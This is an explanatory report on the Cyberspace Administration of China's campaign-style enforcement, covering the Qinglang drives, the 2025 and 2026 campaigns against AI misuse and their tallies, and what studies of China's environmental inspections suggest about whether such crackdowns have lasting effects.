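# Campaign-style and selective enforcement in Chinese internet regulation, and what it implies for AI risk

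## What is campaign-style enforcement, and who runs it on the Chinese internet?

In early November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's regulator for the internet, data and artificial intelligence, began a two-month nationwide drive against false health information online. The technology news site IT Home (IT之家) reported in *重点整治滥用 AI 技术生成健康科普谣言等，中央网信办部署开展专项行动* that the targets ranged from miracle cures and fake doctors to AI-made videos that copy a known expert's face and voice to sell products. The drive is part of a series the CAC calls Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"), and China polices much of its internet through such drives.

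Campaign-style enforcement means enforcement concentrated in announced, time-limited drives with set targets. Under routine enforcement, a regulator inspects and punishes under standing rules all year, at a roughly constant intensity. Someone who poses as a doctor to sell pills cheats the public in any month, but more people look for him during a November drive. The notice that opens a drive may add detail, and that drive's notice from the CAC forbade account profiles that hint at medical credentials with phrases like "a doctor at a certain hospital". But notices rank low in Chinese law. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, places them among documents that are not legally enforceable when an administrative agency issues them. Formal penalties therefore have to rest on laws and regulations that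 are in force all year.

Selective enforcement means applying the same rule to some violators or violations and not to others. Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to use a power it has against a firm, or to delay or soften its use. Both can happen without a campaign, as when an inspector with a steady routine spares his friends for years, and a campaign can treat every offender alike while it lasts. In practice, campaigns and selective enforcement overlap, because a regulator that focuses on one problem for two months has less attention for others.

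The case of DiDi, a ride-hailing company, shows how hard it is to prove that enforcement is selective. In July 2021 the CAC began its first cybersecurity review, against DiDi, two days after the company had raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market. A year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion. Shortly after opening the DiDi review, the CAC had also put two other companies under review. Those cases apparently ended without any announcement from the regulator, and the companies issued short statements that they had fixed unspecified security problems. The CAC may have been lenient with them, or DiDi may have done worse things. The CAC withheld its full DiDi decision on national security grounds and published none for the others, so, as DigiChina complained, other companies had little information to learn from. Outsiders also have little information about why the CAC fined DiDi and not the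 other two.

### From mass campaigns to Qinglang

Campaign-style enforcement is much older than the internet. In *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, the Stanford sociologist Xueguang Zhou takes his first example from 1768, when rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials correctly judged that the incidents were isolated and had no political meaning. The emperor suspected a rebellion, ordered the whole bureaucracy to hunt for its leaders and punished officials who held back, until it was clear by November that no conspiracy existed. Zhou says that in a campaign, the top leadership suspends ordinary procedure, reaches across departmental boundaries and raises the penalty for officials who fail to keep up. He attributes the use of campaigns to the failures of routine administration in a very large country.

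Under Mao Zedong, the campaigns were political and involved the mass of the population. Zhou counts 25 between 1949 and 1976, but he takes the number from a Wikipedia list, so it is best treated as rough. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao replaced reluctant officials, flooded the country with propaganda and set workplaces and districts competing with one another. After his death, the leadership still ordered bursts of effort from above, but aimed them more often at types of offence than at classes of political enemies. In 1983 it began the first "strike hard" (严打) drive against crime, in which police made mass arrests and courts passed quick, heavy sentences. More followed in later decades. Ministries also ran "special rectification" (专项整治) drives in their own fields, such as workplace safety.

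The CAC first used the Qinglang name in 2016 and has run Qinglang campaigns every year since 2020. Between those dates, it ran similar campaigns under other names. The Star's *China's cyber police take aim at 'negative information' in new Internet crackdown* (2019) describes a six-month campaign covering websites, apps, forums, messaging and live-streaming. The yearly Qinglang campaigns grew into a programme with a published list of actions. *Enforcement Trends From China's Cyberspace Regulator in 2022*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports 15 separate actions in 2021 and ten in 2022, on subjects including celebrity fan clubs, recommendation algorithms and children's summer holidays.

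The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, sees the drives as a symptom of "movement-style governance", in which superiors push an agenda down through the system instead of applying rules in a considered way. It points to a two-month drive on "self-media", the accounts that members of the public run. Earlier in the same month, an influencer had faked a viral video about a pupil's homework book lost in Paris, and the CAC put staged fakery at the top of its list of targets.

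Online, though, campaigns and routine enforcement are less distinct than the definitions suggest. In July 2026 the CAC began a four-month drive to protect minors, which Xinhuanet (新华网) reported in *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·未成年人网络保护”专项行动* (2026). At the end of September it added a two-month drive against invented personas in short videos, such as actors posing as destitute delivery riders, as IT Home reported in *重点整治短视频摆拍带娃送外卖、冒充医生律师、包装富二代名媛等，中央网信办部署开展专项行动*. The health drive came five weeks later. If each kept to its announced length, all three were running at once in mid-November. So although each drive is temporary, the CAC is almost always running at least one, and the target changes from month to month.

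China's leaders say they want steadier regulation. In November 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session to strengthen the "long-term mechanism" for governing the internet. Georgetown University's CSET translated the official summary as *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance*. A year later, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文, 2026), used Xi's phrase in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, and also promised to continue the Qinglang campaigns, evidently seeing no conflict between the two.

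Zhuang also gave totals for 2021 to 2025: more than 60 Qinglang drives, 828 million items of illegal or harmful information removed, and action against 170 million accounts. But Perkins Coie, citing the CAC's own results, reported action against about 1.34 billion accounts in 2021 alone. That is nearly eight times Zhuang's five-year total and more than the number of internet users in China. The same results listed only 22 million removed items. Either the CAC changed what it counts or someone made a mistake, and in both cases the totals can't show how enforcement rose or fell.

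### The CAC, a Party office and a state regulator

The CAC began inside the propaganda system. In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up a small internet office under its information office, which was the government name for a Party propaganda body. In 2014 the Party merged that office with the staff of a new leading group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi, and in 2018 it made the group a permanent commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The State Council then described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates". It is both the office of the Party commission and a state regulator. When *Qiushi* introduced Zhuang, it listed his Party posts first, as a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department and director of the commission's office, and his post as director of the state regulator last.

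The CAC uses both names in a campaign. It announces Qinglang drives under its Party name and sends the instructions through Party channels. For example, a 2026 notice on malicious rumours about businesses, which the newsletter Sinocism published, is addressed to the cyberspace offices of the provincial Party committees. For formal punishments, such as the DiDi fine, the CAC typically uses its state name. This dual identity complicates matters for a company that wants to contest its treatment. China's Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that Party organisations generally need not disclose their information under the rules on open government. DigiChina found two lower-court cases that bear on whether anyone can sue a cyberspace office. In Harbin in 2019, the court held that the local office was not an administrative organ open to lawsuits, but in Shanghai a year later, the local office seems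 not to have disputed being the defendant. As of 2022, DigiChina had found no case against the central CAC.

The CAC's powers have grown well beyond propaganda. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two laws of 2021, on data security and personal information, gave it coordinating authority in those fields. It also leads on generative AI. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must register it with the CAC, a process called filing that includes a security assessment. Zhuang reports that more than 1,300 services had done so by December 2026. Much of the assessment concerns content security, which means keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of a system's output. Most of the technical standards for AI safety come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance.

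### Local offices, the police and the ministries

Provincial and city cyberspace offices carry out the drives. In the health notice, the CAC told them to take responsibility for the platforms in their territory, make sure the platforms inspected themselves, and publish "typical cases" as a warning to others. Most of their dealings with companies stop short of a penalty. In 2025, local branches called in 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to CAC figures reported by MLex, a regulatory news service. That is about eleven talks for every fine. The figures do not show which firms received only a talk, information that a study of forbearance would need.

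The quality of this local work varies a lot. *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024), a study by a US defence contractor's subsidiary for a commission of the US Congress, found that duties overlap and that orders come without the money to carry them out. It also found that local officials often delete content crudely, against central guidance, because they want to keep their district calm and get promoted.

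Green and colleagues stress that no single body is in charge of enforcement. The Central Propaganda Department is involved alongside the CAC. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, can detain people and has its own campaign, "Clean Net 2026". *China's MPS handles over 36,000 cyber-related cases so far this year* (Du, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that police had handled more than 36,000 cases under the campaign by mid-September. Over 11,000 of these concerned online rumours, some of them AI-generated. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecoms and technology industries. The market regulator polices advertising and competition, and in April 2026 it started a six-month drive on internet advertising, according to GMT8 Press' *Crack down on Internet advertising illegal activities strongly reflected by the masses* (2026).

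On some subjects the agencies act together. The CAC, the industry ministry and the police jointly announced the 2026 campaigns on personal information (English text in Sabio, 2026, *Announcement by the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission*). The CAC also coordinated with the police on the 2026 campaign against AI misuse, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*. In its early years, however, the CAC struggled to rein in the propaganda department, the police and the industry ministry, which all had more resources, according to the Lowy Institute.

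### The platforms' "primary responsibility"

Companies do most of the daily work of finding and deleting posts. Under Chinese rules a platform bears "primary responsibility" (主体责任) for what it hosts, so the CAC can punish the company for a user's post if the company failed to manage it. Green and colleagues conclude from Party publications that publishers, internet providers and app operators censor in advance to avoid penalties, though they warn that secrecy rules out a full count. Many of these companies run their own moderation systems or pay contractors to moderate for them. Zhuang calls platforms the "first gate" and complains that some still care more about traffic than responsibility.

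The duty reaches individual employees. In March 2022 a deputy director of the CAC presented that year's Qinglang programme to executives at the offices of Sina Weibo, a microblogging company. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and others were also required to attend. According to Perkins Coie, he told them to assign each task to a specific post and a named person, and to put those people in charge of particular sections such as trending topics and fan groups. The CAC enforces such demands with penalties. In September 2025 it punished three popular platforms for neglecting content management and opened a two-month drive against content that stirs up conflict or spreads gloom, as The Standard reported in *China says combating malicious content in two month social media crackdown*.

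This arrangement lets a modest bureaucracy police more than a billion users. It also limits each drive to what platforms can recognise. In the health drive, the CAC asked platforms to build keyword libraries and improve their detection of swapped faces and cloned voices, tasks that a moderation team knows how to approach.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

The CAC's remit now includes AI systems. Zhuang writes that governance has expanded from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It is much less clear whether it will extend to the most dangerous things such systems might do.

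A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so the developer cannot recall them. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm that is hard to reverse. Such harm can come from misuse, for example when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack. It can also come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot stop or correct it.

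Among the risks of new technology, Zhuang lists one that sounds close to the last of these, 技术失控 ("technology out of control"), alongside inaccurate information and ethical lapses. But his examples are deepfakes, false information, poisoned training data, criminals who exploit agents, and algorithms that trap or addict their users. None of them involves a system escaping its operators' control, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that the CAC is considering that risk.

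One question is whether the Chinese authorities would use campaigns against catastrophic risks from frontier models. The leadership chooses the targets, and the authorities have switched them quickly before, from fan clubs in 2021 to AI misuse a few years later. Another question is whether they would spare strategically favoured firms, meaning companies whose success the state treats as a national goal, such as the leading AI developers. The CAC has its own reasons to hesitate before acting against these firms. In the passage where he calls for tighter supervision of AI, Zhuang also commits the agency to achieving breakthroughs in core technologies and getting them into use.

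## How does a Qinglang campaign work, and what did the two AI campaigns do?

The CAC has run two Qinglang campaigns against the misuse of AI, a three-month one that began on 30 April 2025 and a four-month one that began on 30 April 2026. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) described the second as a wider version of the first, with new targets such as data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), digital humans and AI agents. The 2026 campaign is a useful example of how a Qinglang campaign works because the CAC published its targets in advance and reported on both phases.

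### The notice and its targets

A campaign usually starts as an entry in the CAC's plan for the year, and the CAC then issues a separate notice for it. The 2026 notice on malicious rumours about businesses, in Sinocism's translation, opens with a reference to the year's "work arrangements" and sets a length of two months. It then sets out the goals, with an order to act "strictly and swiftly", and lists the tasks under four problems. The tasks are quite concrete, and the first is to stop people hyping bad news about a company around its stock market listing, its financial results or a product launch.

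The CAC issued its AI notice on 30 April 2026 and published the main points on its WeChat account the same day, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (*網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*). The notice listed fourteen problems, seven for each phase.

In the first phase, local offices were to deal with the companies that build and offer AI services, and leave most of what users post until later. The stated purpose was to "strengthen governance of AI technology at the source" (強化AI技術源頭治理), according to the Hong Kong news agency etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦就AI應用亂象開展四個月整治行動，關注AI數據投毒等問題* (2026).

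The first problem on the list was failure to file, and the CAC said it would tolerate no service that "should have filed but has not" (應備未備). The second was weak security checks and content filters on platforms, the third was unsafe training data, and the fourth was data poisoning, which an outsider can use to steer a model's later answers. The fifth was labelling. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video in China have had to carry a visible or embedded label, as Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) explains, and the CAC also targeted people who sell tools or lessons for removing it. The sixth was a mix of unlawful uses, such as offering face-swaps without the person's permission, and the seventh was poor security management of open-source models.

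The second phase dealt with what people make with AI. The first problem on the CAC's list was "digital swill", its name for mass-produced material that Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes as having "muddled logic, harmful values, and distorted cultural narratives". Next came false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content, and harm to minors. The sixth was using AI to run "water armies" (水军, or astroturfing), groups of fake or paid accounts that pose as ordinary users. The seventh was apps that break the rules, including sexual chat companions, "one-click undressing" tools and AI fortune-tellers.

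Some of these targets are very specific, such as the improper "revival" of dead people, in which a seller uses photographs and recordings to make a moving, talking likeness. HK01 reported that some sellers on shopping sites charge only a few yuan, while one provider had completed 693 orders in a year at several thousand yuan or more each.

The 2025 campaign had much the same structure. China Daily (2025) described a first phase aimed at unfiled services, tools that clone a face or voice without consent, and missing labels, followed by a second phase against fake news, pornography and impersonation. In the first phase, the CAC also told local offices to look for AI that misled students or patients or disturbed financial markets. The 2025 campaign already used the phrase about the source, which appears as "source governance of AI technology" in Wininger's English version in *China Launches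 Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse of AI”*.

### Local offices, platforms and the public

Provincial offices decide how to carry out the notice, and they sometimes act before the CAC does. In March 2026, Beijing's cyberspace office began a one-month drive called "Clear and Bright Capital, AI for Good" (清朗京华·AI向善). etnet's *【ＡＩ】北京市啟動專項行動，整治AI換臉、AI生成謠言等濫用AI技術亂象* lists five targets, including AI-made pornography, advertisements that use athletes' and actors' likenesses without permission, and forged official announcements. All five overlap with problems listed in the national notice, which came six weeks later.

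The CAC described the provinces' work in its July report on the first phase, which Xinhuanet carried. Beijing combined self-inspection by platforms with routine patrols, technical screening and checks on tip-offs. Shanghai set different requirements for different types of platform. Zhejiang's approach was the most technical. It checked how well models screened their output, whether their training data was safe and whether that data had been poisoned. It then had companies improve how their systems judge meaning and run frequent regression tests, which repeat old tests after each change to see whether anything has broken. Guangdong brought several departments together and used site visits and disciplinary talks.

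In the second phase, Zhejiang's office held a separate consultation with each major platform, and Guangdong's met platforms regularly and followed up with individual apps. The CAC's descriptions, mostly one sentence each, show what kinds of work the offices reported, but it is hard to tell from them how many companies an office visited or what it found.

Platforms then inspect themselves. For the second phase, the CAC reported that the large social media companies had enlarged their libraries of faces, voiceprints and known violations so their systems could automatically recognise more fakes. The companies also issued 46 public notices about their clean-up work. App stores run by phone makers retested apps they had already approved. In the first phase, one store had added a check on whether AI apps had filed with the CAC and labelled their output, providing a second check after the CAC's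 filing system. One AI developer reported blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its model, a rare mention of cyber misuse among measures that mostly concern content.

In June 2026 the CAC also opened a special reporting area where the public could send in complaints for the campaign by hotline, website or app. According to GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"*, it accepted complaints in fourteen categories, which are the fourteen problems in the April notice. A citizen could in principle report an unfiled large model or poisoned training data, but few people outside a company can see either one, and a fake doctor is much easier to spot.

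It is unclear how much the complaints contribute. The CAC gave no number for the special area in either of its two phase reports. Beijing's office opened a similar channel during the first phase of the 2025 campaign and handled 26 reports, according to *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025). More than 960,000 items of content were deleted nationally in that phase, so in 2025, at least, most deletions must have begun some other way.

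### What happens to offenders

The CAC usually describes its results with the verb 处置, "dealt with", which can mean closing an account or banning it from posting for a week. English-language reports often use stronger words. The CAC wrote that offices had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts in the first phase of 2026, but the Global Times reported that the authorities had "removed" the products and "suspended" the accounts. A year earlier, Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* reported that the authorities had shut down more than 3,700 accounts, while Jiang wrote only that the CAC had "handled" them. For posts and other content, the Chinese verb is 清理, "cleaned up", which most naturally means deletion, so it is safer to read those figures as removals.

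The CAC also publishes "typical cases" as part of a campaign. In September 2026 it published seven, one for each problem in the second phase. In the report carried by the state portal China.com.cn, the cases cover 23 accounts on Douyin, Weibo, WeChat and other platforms, and asterisks replace some characters in each account name. Some accounts had used AI to give *Journey to the West* and other classics altered characters and lurid plots. Others had faked disaster scenes and rescues, or posted AI-made images of pregnant children.

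The CAC said the accounts in each of the first six cases had been "dealt with according to law and agreement" (依法依约处置). The "agreement" is presumably the platform's terms of use, so some of these outcomes may be a company enforcing its own contract, with no official penalty. The seventh case concerns four products, their names partly masked, with AI agents whose pictures or conversations were sexual. The CAC listed warnings, fines, removal and closure as measures against operators who refuse to make corrections, but did not say which operator received which.

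The authorities can be more open than this. On 28 April 2026, two days before the campaign began, the CAC announced that the video editor CapCut (剪映), the app Cat Box and the website Jimeng AI had failed to label synthetic content properly. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) lists the products, the laws they broke, including the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on labelling, and the measures taken, which included official talks, correction orders and warnings. This announcement tells outsiders more about enforcement than the seven typical cases do, because it links a named product to a specific rule and a penalty.

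The police also give more detail, at least about individuals. They published ten cases of AI-generated rumours from 2026 as part of their "Clean Internet 2026" campaign (also translated as "Clean Net"). Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* describes six of them. A user surnamed Ma had faked a video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing at Zhangjiajie, a tourist site in Hunan, and another, surnamed Shu, had made up a production line for toxic rice. Ma and one other person faced criminal compulsory measures, which range from bail to arrest, and the other four received administrative penalties. The article describes what each person did and whether the case was criminal, but doesn't give the severity of the administrative penalties.

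### The official tallies

Finally, the CAC publishes totals. The table gives them for three of the four phases of the two AI campaigns.

| Phase | Date of report | AI products, sites and apps | Items of content | Accounts | Other removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 20 June 2025 | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 | – |
| 2026, first | 6 July 2026 | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 1,300 AI goods on sale; 9 open-source datasets |
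| 2026, second | 2 September 2026 | over 2,400 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | – |

The figures in the last row must start with the second phase of the 2026 campaign, because they are lower than those from the first phase alone. They list 5.61 million items, compared with 6 million in the first phase, and 2,400 sites and apps, compared with 14,000 products. However, the Chinese text calls the figures "cumulative to date" (截至目前，累计), and Xinhua presented them in English as results of the nationwide campaign. Together, the two phases come to about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts, if the CAC counted nothing twice.

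The four-month campaign was due to finish at the end of August. In its September report, the CAC still referred to summing up the results as a future task. It doesn't seem to have published a closing report with combined totals since then.

By the end of September it had moved on to the two-month drive against invented personas in short videos. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc chấn chỉnh việc xây dựng hình tượng giả* reports that the new drive again covered AI-made likenesses of famous people. A missing label had been an offence in the AI campaign, but under the new drive, according to the article, platforms could no longer use a label such as "AI-generated" or "fictional" to escape responsibility.

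### What the tallies can and cannot show

Between the first phases of 2025 and 2026, the number of products rose fourfold, items sixfold and accounts sevenfold. Part of the rise is due to timing, because the 2025 report came out 51 days after the campaign began and the 2026 report came out 67 days after. If each count ran up to its publication date, the daily rate rose about threefold for products and fivefold for items and accounts. That increase is still large and probably reflects more work by local offices and platforms, but we can't tell from these counts whether a rule-breaker was more likely to be caught in 2026.

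To know that, we would need to know how much AI content there was, and it was growing extremely fast. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc cai nghiện phim ngắn AI cho giới trẻ* reports that Douyin carried 655 new AI-made dramas in August 2025 and 74,313 in August 2026, or one every 36 seconds. AI had cut the cost of making a short drama from at least 300,000 yuan to 20,000 or less. Dramas are only one kind of content, and most of them break no rule. But if other AI content grew even a tenth as fast, the authorities may have removed a smaller share of AI content while removing more in total.

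The units are also unclear. Jiang reports that platforms in Zhejiang alone intercepted and cleared more than 25.5 million items and queries during the first phase of the 2025 campaign, while the national total for that phase was 960,000 items. Zhejiang's figure is more than 26 times the national one, so the two must count different things. The word "queries" suggests that Zhejiang's platforms included requests that their AI systems refused to answer, which the CAC apparently left out of its total.

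The Shanghai figures are also strange. Eight days before the CAC published its national total, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that Shanghai's office had got more than 820,000 posts removed and about 2,700 AI agents taken down. If the CAC counted in the same way, Shanghai accounted for 85% of the items nationwide and about three-quarters of the products. Although Shanghai has some large platforms, such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, Weibo and Douyin are in Beijing and Tencent is in Guangdong, and it is hard to believe that platforms outside Shanghai produced only 140,000 violations. More likely, the provinces reported on different bases or some had hardly begun, in which case the national total depends heavily on which offices reported and how they counted.

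The same deletion may also appear in more than one total. In July 2026 the CAC began its four-month drive to protect minors. OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists "toxic animations" and inappropriate AI personas among the drive's targets. The second phase of the AI campaign also covered such animations, so a platform that deleted one in August could have reported it under either drive or both. The CAC published no counting rules or outside audit with the totals. Offices and platforms also have a reason to report high figures, since removing a lot of content makes them look diligent.

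It is also unclear how many of the removals the campaign caused, since platforms delete prohibited material all year. The two phases of 2026 allow a rough check, because only the second concentrated on content. If a campaign's targets strongly affected what platforms removed, deletions should have jumped in July. The first phase averaged about 90,000 items a day, and the second averaged only slightly more, about 97,000, if it began straight after the July report. Much of the item count may be ordinary moderation that platforms would have done anyway, or the first phase may already have included a lot of content work. The account figures fit the plan better, since they nearly doubled when the CAC turned to users.

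The product count is less informative about large AI models than it seems. The 14,000 products of 2026 are roughly ten times the 1,300 or so generative AI services that, by Zhuang's count, have completed filing. Most were probably small products built on someone else's model. For 2025, Xinhua mentions mini-programs, which run inside a larger app, along with web applications and AI agents, and Shanghai's 2,700 takedowns were all agents. In the September typical cases, an agent is a chat character with a cover picture and a profile, which a platform can delete quickly. Forcing a developer to retrain a large model or take it offline would be a much bigger step, but it would add only one product to the tally, the same as removing a lewd chatbot.

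The tallies are better evidence of where the authorities looked. The nine open-source datasets are few compared with the 6 million items, but their removal shows that local offices or platforms examined publicly downloadable training material. The CAC did not say what was in the datasets or who had published them. It also gave no figures for unfiled large models, the first problem on its list, or for open-source models, the last problem listed for the first phase.

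## Why does the Chinese state regulate by campaign, and do the effects last?

The CAC's tallies cover only what offices and platforms removed during a campaign, so they can't show whether people behaved better afterward. The evidence is much better for factories and power plants, because air monitors keep running after the inspectors leave. Most of what researchers know about the lasting effects of Chinese campaigns therefore comes from studies of pollution.

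*The Campaign Enforcement Style* (Van Rooij, 2016) describes the usual pattern in China as long periods of lax enforcement with few inspections, followed by short periods of strong, coercive enforcement. Scholars disagree about why the state keeps to this pattern. Some blame a shortage of resources, and others blame officials who won't enforce the rules until their superiors make them. Still others think the leadership mainly wants the public to see it acting.

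### Three explanations

The resource argument goes back to Wang Huning, who taught politics at Fudan University in 1990 and later joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership. *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance and the Way Forward* (Feng, 2019) summarises his view that governing a society of China's size takes more resources than the state has, and that this shortage determines how the state regulates more than anyone's preferences do. A government that can't inspect everything all year inspects one thing at a time. In 2017 Chang Jiwen, of a research centre under the State Council, argued much the same about pollution. If they are right, campaigns should become rarer as the state gets richer and monitoring gets cheaper.

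Zhou traces the problem to the bureaucracy itself. Local officials know more about their districts than their superiors do, but few formal rules protect them if a superior turns against them. In ordinary times, they therefore take few risks and often don't report problems. Once a superior makes his wishes clear, the same dependence makes them rush to carry out his orders, and they often go too far. Zhou quotes the emperor of the soul-stealing affair, who complained that when he was lenient in one or two cases, "all the officials scurry to be lenient", and that the same happened when he was strict. A campaign relies on this habit to override normal procedure. Zhou expects campaigns when a crisis overwhelms that procedure or exposes faults in it, or when the leadership changes direction.

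Officials may also have good reasons to protect a local company. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) describes the case of Laoganma, a maker of a popular sauce and a major taxpayer in the city of Guiyang. People complained for a long time about greasy fumes from its plants. But to attract the company, the local government had taken on the cost of its pollution control and signed a contract that restricted enforcement by the local environmental bureau, so more staff at the bureau would have made little difference. In April 2017 a central inspection team arrived in the province and received 19 complaints about the fumes in three days. After repeated talks with officials, the company reportedly changed its technology and moved its factory.

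The third explanation is that campaigns bolster the Party's legitimacy. Yin and Mou (2022) write in *Centralized Law Enforcement in Contemporary China* that the Party uses them to show it can solve problems that have built up under everyday administration. Their example is "Sweep Away Black", a campaign against organised crime that ran from 2018 to 2020. Hillman (2021) conducted 31 interviews with officials, police and citizens for *Law, Order and Social Control in Xi's China*, and calls the campaign a populist initiative to bolster the Party's legitimacy and strengthen social control. In 2019 nearly every café and restaurant he visited had a sign on the table listing the offences and a police hotline. If the leadership mostly wants to be seen to act, it can tolerate the problem returning later.

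### A firm's calculation

A simple invented example shows why the problem might come back. Suppose that obeying a rule costs a firm 1 million yuan a month, and that the fine for breaking it is 10 million. If the firm cares only about money, it complies in any month when

chance of punishment × fine ≥ cost of compliance.

The threshold is therefore a 10% chance of punishment per month. Under routine enforcement the chance is 2%, so the expected fine is 200,000 yuan and breaking the rule is much cheaper than complying. During a four-month campaign the chance is 50%, so the expected fine is 5 million yuan and the firm complies. The average monthly chance over the year is (4 × 50% + 8 × 2%) ÷ 12, or 18%, which is well above the threshold, but the firm complies for only four months.

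The table compares this campaign with other ways of enforcing the same rule.

| Pattern of enforcement | Average monthly chance of punishment | Months of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% every month | 2% | 0 |
| 6% every month | 6% | 0 |
| 14% for four announced months, 2% in the rest | 6% | 4 |
| 10% every month | 10% | 12 |
| 50% for four announced months, 2% in the rest | 18% | 4 |
| 50% for four months the firm can't identify, 2% in the rest | 18% | 12 |

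If the chance of punishment rises in proportion to the regulator's effort, a steady 10% chance would get compliance all year for little more than half the effort of the big campaign. But a regulator that can only sustain an average of 6% gets no compliance if it spreads its inspectors evenly, and four months of compliance if it concentrates them. This example illustrates Wang's argument, which economists have also made in a more general form. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, showed that intermittent crackdowns can be part of the best monitoring strategy for many of the goals a police force might have, and found support in Belgian data on speeding. So campaigns make sense only for a regulator that can't reach the threshold all year.

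The last row of the table holds only if the firm can't tell a campaign month from any other. It then faces an 18% risk every month and complies throughout. A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan came close to this. Police held unannounced roadside checks for drunk drivers, and researchers randomised how often and where. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* reports that night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%, and that the effect outlasted the checks. The CAC, by contrast, announces the length and targets of each Qinglang campaign at the start.

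Whether a campaign's effects last also depends on whether firms face a recurring or a one-time cost to comply. A firm that pays every month can stop paying when the campaign ends. If it complies by making a single large payment, for example for new equipment or for registering with the regulator, it has little to gain from returning to its old practices.

### Power plants after the inspectors leave

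China's central environmental inspections are the best test of this logic so far. Between December 2015 and late 2017, teams from Beijing visited every mainland province for about a month each. They made unannounced visits to firms and took complaints from the public. The authorities punished more than 29,000 companies, fined them 1.4 billion yuan in total and held almost 18,000 officials to account.

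*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) studied sulphur dioxide, a pollutant from burning coal, around 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. It used weekly averages from the air monitor nearest each plant to compare cities under inspection with cities that inspectors had not yet reached. The comparison is fairly convincing because the order in which provinces were inspected had little to do with how polluted they were, and local officials learned of a visit only shortly before it.

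In the version published in 2023, sulphur dioxide was 25 to 52% lower in cities under inspection than in cities still waiting for a visit. After the teams left, pollution rose again, reversing 54 to 62% of that reduction on average. In the 2020 version, the fall was smaller, at 25 to 27%, and pollution returned to its starting level within 24 to 36 weeks. In both versions, more than half of the improvement disappeared within months.

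Karplus and Wu also worked out how the plants had probably cut their sulphur dioxide emissions. About 80% already had scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. By one estimate, running a scrubber costs as much as a quarter of a generator's profit margin. To check whether the plants had burned less coal instead, Karplus and Wu looked at nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with output, at plants with no equipment for removing them. These fell by only 3 to 7% during the inspections, far too little to explain the drop in sulphur dioxide, so most of the plants had probably turned their scrubbers on and later turned them off again. After the inspectors left, nitrogen oxides rose 3 to 6% above their earlier level for nearly six months, which suggests that some plants were making up for lost production.

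Two other studies of the same inspections reached different results. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that the improvement in city air persisted after the inspections, mainly for sulphur dioxide and PM10 (coarse airborne particles). *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* (2019) found significant falls in particles and carbon monoxide, but none in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or ozone. Both studies used regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in the data when a policy begins, but a change in the weather or the heating season can cause a similar jump in air quality data. Feng and Cheng's team also compared inspected with uninspected places, which makes this error less likely. But Karplus and Wu's result seems the most reliable for sulphur dioxide, because they measured close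 to the plants and could explain how the plants had cut their emissions and why they stopped.

### Inspections that come back

When the inspections started, no one knew whether the teams would return. At the end of the first round, the central government announced that they would, and a second round ran from 2019 to 2022. Firms that expect another visit have more reason to keep behaving well, and Shen and colleagues tested whether these firms did so.

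The paper matches data from automatic smokestack monitors with confidential government statistics on firms in six polluting industries, giving 16,870 yearly observations of firms from 2014 to 2018. Before the inspections, firms that mattered more to the local economy broke emission standards more often. Each extra percentage point of a city's industrial output that a firm produced was associated with about 7% more violations. (The paper gives the figure as 0.07%, but its regression uses something close to the logarithm of violations, which implies the larger number.) The gap between more and less important firms narrowed gradually from 2016. It was no longer statistically significant in 2017 or in 2018, when no national round of inspections was under way.

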